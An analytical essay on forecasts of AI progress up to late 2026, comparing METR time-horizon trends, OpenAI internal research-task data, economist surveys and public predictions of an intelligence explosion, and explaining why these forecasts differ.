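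Some people expected too much progress, mainly over shorter periods. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably convincing, and gave an eight-hour horizon by August as an example of what that might look like. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress that summer than occurred. Commenters on tdo's thread noted that it predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by the end of August, when the best model had scored 75%. One of them called GPT-5's horizon strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve.

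A few months later, progress again outpaced forecasts. Around the time *METR Time Horizons* was published, the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher who had recently joined METR, calls a set of forecasts made a month earlier "much too conservative". So the eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had considered for August 2025 arrived about six months late, a small error compared with those in forecasts about mathematics.

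Given this record, there is reason to doubt any claim that AI won't pass a well-defined test within ten years, and almost as much reason to doubt a claim that it will pass one by a particular month. The record is less informative about AI research or scientific progress, where few forecasts have come due. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

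### From test scores to real work

METR's tasks are clearly specified and designed for someone new to the project. A professional who already knows the work would often finish them sooner. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of a professional's ordinary job.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of real research tasks inside the company that AI agents completed alone. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

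Fitting curves like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This is a doubling every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests. But the horizons are much shorter than on METR's tests, where Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. At 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. These estimates are rough, especially the two at 80%, which extend the curves to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

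The choice of success rate helps to explain why Naam, who uses 80%, finds that real work is falling further behind the benchmark trend every month. Someone who can easily check an agent's work and discard the failures may care more about the 50% figure and would see rapid progress in the same data, while someone who needs results they can trust would see very little. A forecast of scientific progress has to consider both cases, because checking takes a moment in some fields and years in others.

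Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for concrete events instead of relying on one trend. They think people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or does more than half of AI research. AI arguably passed the first marker when agents rebuilt METR's 16,000-line program, though they had a finished program to copy, which most projects don't.

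### Unreleased models and deliberate delays

Public trends date each model by its release, and companies can keep their best models private. If the delay between training and release grows, the public trend looks slower than actual progress, though a constant delay does not change its slope. Suppose AI's horizon actually doubles every four months, and over a year companies lengthen the delay by three months. The public sees only nine months of progress in that year, so the doubling time appears to be more than five months. Outsiders could mistake this for AI reaching its limits. METR cautions that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models.

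This problem has already arisen at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research.

In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimated effect is so small because a late training run can use whatever the researchers have discovered in the meantime, and other companies keep working. The estimate comes from a model that had recently failed to predict the speed of AI research, so the exact number of days is unreliable. The more reliable conclusion is that a pause at one company,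 in one part of its work, delays progress by much less than the length of the pause.

A pause by the whole industry could have a far larger effect, and trends can't predict one because the past data contain no example. Lifland and his co-authors say their 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they also call for a pause because they believe the date. If governments and companies agreed to pause, AI would fall behind the forecast even if the calculation behind it was right. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting what would happen under different policies, which would also let people judge later whether a date was missed because the model was bad or because AI development was deliberately slowed.

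## What experts expect and where they disagree

Experts' forecasts vary widely depending on whether the question is about AI itself, technology or the economy. Most survey respondents expect AI to become much more capable by 2030, but the typical economist expects the economy to grow at about its present rate. Some AI forecasters expect machines to overtake people at nearly everything in 2027.

### Growth with very capable AI

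*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of what AI might do to the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took about eight hours on average.

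Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it does almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can finish years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

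On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public 18%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly economic growth, averaged over the five years before each date:

| Group | 2030 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
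| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The growth forecasts for 2030 are close to the 2.4% a year that the economy had averaged over the previous five years. They are slightly higher than those of most government and private forecasters, who expected only about 2% for the same period because the population is ageing.

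If AI progresses rapidly, experts expect growth of around 4% a year, similar to the boom after the Second World War. A steep acceleration would require more than 20%. Economists are much less sure about growth in this rapid scenario than about future growth in general, but even in this scenario the typical economist sees only a one in ten chance of growth above 7% a year by 2050. AI experts see the same chance of growth above 9.3%.

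The forecasts for total factor productivity, which economists use to measure improvements in technology, are more directly relevant to technological progress. It was growing by about 1% a year, and economists expected it to grow by 1.5% a year by 2050. In the rapid scenario, where AI can do years of research in months, they expected 2.5%, about two and a half times the earlier rate. AI experts also gave 2.5% for that scenario, and superforecasters gave 2.2%.

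In their written explanations, economists mostly cited slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of chips and power. Narayanan and Kapoor and the weak-link economists make largely the same arguments. The survey shows that many economists find these arguments convincing, which is weaker evidence than a test of the arguments would be.

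Only 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. Its pages prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. The experts also answered before most of AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems and before METR examined Anthropic. Those events might have raised the odds of rapid progress, but the rapid scenario also requires very capable robots, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence about those.

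The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a newer survey that questions computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers every month for three years. In the February 2026 wave, its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues had found, but their economic forecasts were about the same. The respondents were different people, so the comparison can't show whether anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that experts can become more optimistic about AI without expecting much more growth.

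### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do, according to thezvi, in *The Three AI Pills*.

 

Tom Cunningham argued the same in 2025. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among economists. About 98% of the disagreement in the economists' forecasts for 2030 was over how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI capability, rather than over how capable AI would be.

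Economists' disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is explains little of the difference between their growth forecasts. The middle half gave it a chance of between 7% and 20%. Growth in that scenario is only about one percentage point higher than in the other two, so moving from 7% to 20% adds just 0.13 points to a growth forecast. Estimates of growth in the rapid scenario itself varied more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%. Economists' uncertainty about their own answers, rather than disagreement between them, made up more than 80% of the total spread.

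The economics writer James Pethokoukis has a similar doubt. In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he reviews a later scenario by the AI Futures Project and finds its economic argument weak, even if one accepts its technological argument.

However, the 98% figure probably understates how much people disagree about AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, and in a weak-link model, growth depends heavily on whether a few tasks remain. Two economists who make different assumptions about the remaining tasks will forecast different growth, and the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economics. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so forecasts for 2050 depend on respondents' own assumptions about another twenty years of AI progress.

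In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience of AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters directly about faster AI progress. The participants estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The measure of progress combines computation with better algorithms. For example, a model trained with twice the computation, using algorithms that need half as much, counts as a fourfold advance.

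The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. This suggests that much of their disagreement was over whether AI would become that good at research.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold speed-up in AI. But most of the experts took a threefold speed-up to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this, so the two groups were partly imagining different levels of AI capability. The study had only 18 participants,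 and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different participants could have changed the medians considerably.

Nobody can say yet whether AI progress will speed up threefold. METR's November 2026 estimate was that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace, but it used a different starting period. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. If AI progress starts that period at twice the old pace and speeds up steadily, it has to reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average three times. The superforecasters' 8% now looks low, because AI progress at one leading company has probably sped up well before AI can do a month of open-ended research. Both groups also thought improvements made after the main training run were the most likely source of a speed-up, which fits the role reinforcement learning has played since.

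### What AI researchers say about an explosion

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely.

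The question almost exactly matches the threshold for a steep acceleration and covers technology as a whole. But the 53% includes people who chose the middle answer, "about even chance". Respondents were also judging an argument that assumed AI was already doing the research, so the result doesn't mean half of them expected a tenfold speed-up by any particular date. The survey predates AI systems that can work alone for hours, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

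Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking for their reasons as well as their opinions. The group consisted of 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies, 9 academics and 5 others. Twenty interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to help with programming first, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole projects.

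Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen people distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student pointed out that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field, so it is difficult to train a model to recognise one.

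Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome, as LeCun and Sutton do. These proportions are weak evidence about the whole profession, because Field and colleagues found 10 of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations, and sought out people who had thought about the subject.

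Interviewees also said what would change their minds, and AI has since met some of those conditions. One professor wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far longer than that, though a proof checker made the task easier than ordinary programming. Another interviewee suggested waiting until AI made researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have reported a gain of that size, but only in informal polls.

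Experts commit themselves to much less when they have to agree on a common text. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, a range that excludes almost no outcome.

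### The alarm of November 2026

After METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

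Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, gave three public lectures that month. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already begun to automate mathematics. In an interview reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development. In March 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse had described him as thinking a slow ramp-up more likely than a runaway process.

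Ajeya Cotra of METR was more tentative. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" here means extending a trend without allowing for what might interrupt it.

These statements are not independent. All of these forecasters had seen METR's report, most of whose key evidence is secret, and Cotra and Christiano are married. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also changed its dates before. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. METR's estimate contradicted that assumption. One assumption can shift such a forecast by years in either direction, so the forecast is not precise enough to single out 2027.

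One sceptic complained that METR's report "is missing too much". On 18 November OpenAI published richer data about its own models and found that their rate of progress had increased only slightly, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Mother Jones adds that recent gains came with huge increases in spending, which may not continue. It also says that even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the worst dangers to be a few years away. thezvi, who took METR's findings seriously, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

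Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo later in the month. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that chances of 20% and 50% call for much the same preparation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but in 2024 he and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 at roughly even, if AI can broadly replace human labour.

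Others doubt that intelligence is enough to make science advance much faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that one of them will eventually surpass people. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will stop improving, but not to Pinker's point about experiments. The AI risk researcher Malcolm Murray said that "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay changes in society even if AI developed quickly (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Irish Examiner, January 2026).

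Company leaders had made bold forecasts well before this. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, whereas the economists in the survey expected 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress. In November 2026, however, Anthropic sounded more cautious than the independent forecasters in its response to METR's report.

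### Why the answers differ

Many forecasts that seem to conflict are answers to different questions:

| Group or person | Question | Date | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | When machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Late 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | When machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Late 2023 | 2116 |
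| AI forecasting experts | Threefold speed-up in AI progress before 2029 | 2025 | 20% |
| Superforecasters | Threefold speed-up in AI progress before 2029 | 2025 | 8% |
| Economists | Yearly US growth by 2030 | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2.5% |
| Economists | Yearly US growth by 2030, if AI progress is rapid | October 2025 to February 2026 | 3.3% |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 |
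| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | 2040 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | November 2026 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | November 2026 | Over 50% |

Lifland's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 are 13 years apart, but an AI could replace AI researchers long before machines can do every job. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts ability and use separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will take ten years or more before AI actually does half of them. Quoting only the first forecast would make him sound much closer to Kokotajlo than to an economist, and quoting only the second would do the opposite.

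Framing can matter as much as definition. The 2023 survey produced dates 69 years apart for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation, even though occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Different respondents answered the two questions, and those asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. Whatever the cause, a gap that large means neither date is a settled belief of the profession. The AAAI survey's question about "current AI approaches" is open to similar doubts.

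People's opinions about AI also affect where they work. Some company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for AI companies. Another interviewee said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots. Survey results from either place therefore partly reflect who chose to work there and what they feel free to say.

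People inside the companies also use unreleased models, so they know things that outsiders don't. One former company researcher described watching a series of confident objections to AI progress turn out to be false. The information gap may widen, because half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. But people with inside information don't all reach the same conclusion, as the differing reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show.

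Commercial interest is harder to allow for because it can bias forecasts in either direction. Companies that need investors have reason to promise rapid progress, and companies that fear regulation have reason to play it down. Commercial interest can't explain why the most alarming forecasts of November 2026 came mainly from people outside the companies. But outside evaluators aren't wholly separate from the companies they study. A co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw.

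The deepest disagreement may be about which trend will continue by default. Economists start from the long record of 2% growth and want strong evidence before they predict a break, while AI forecasters start from abilities that have doubled every few months and want a reason to think the doubling will stop. Either trend could mislead, because the 2% comes from a period when people had to do all the research, and the doublings come from a few years in which spending on AI grew far faster than it can grow for long.
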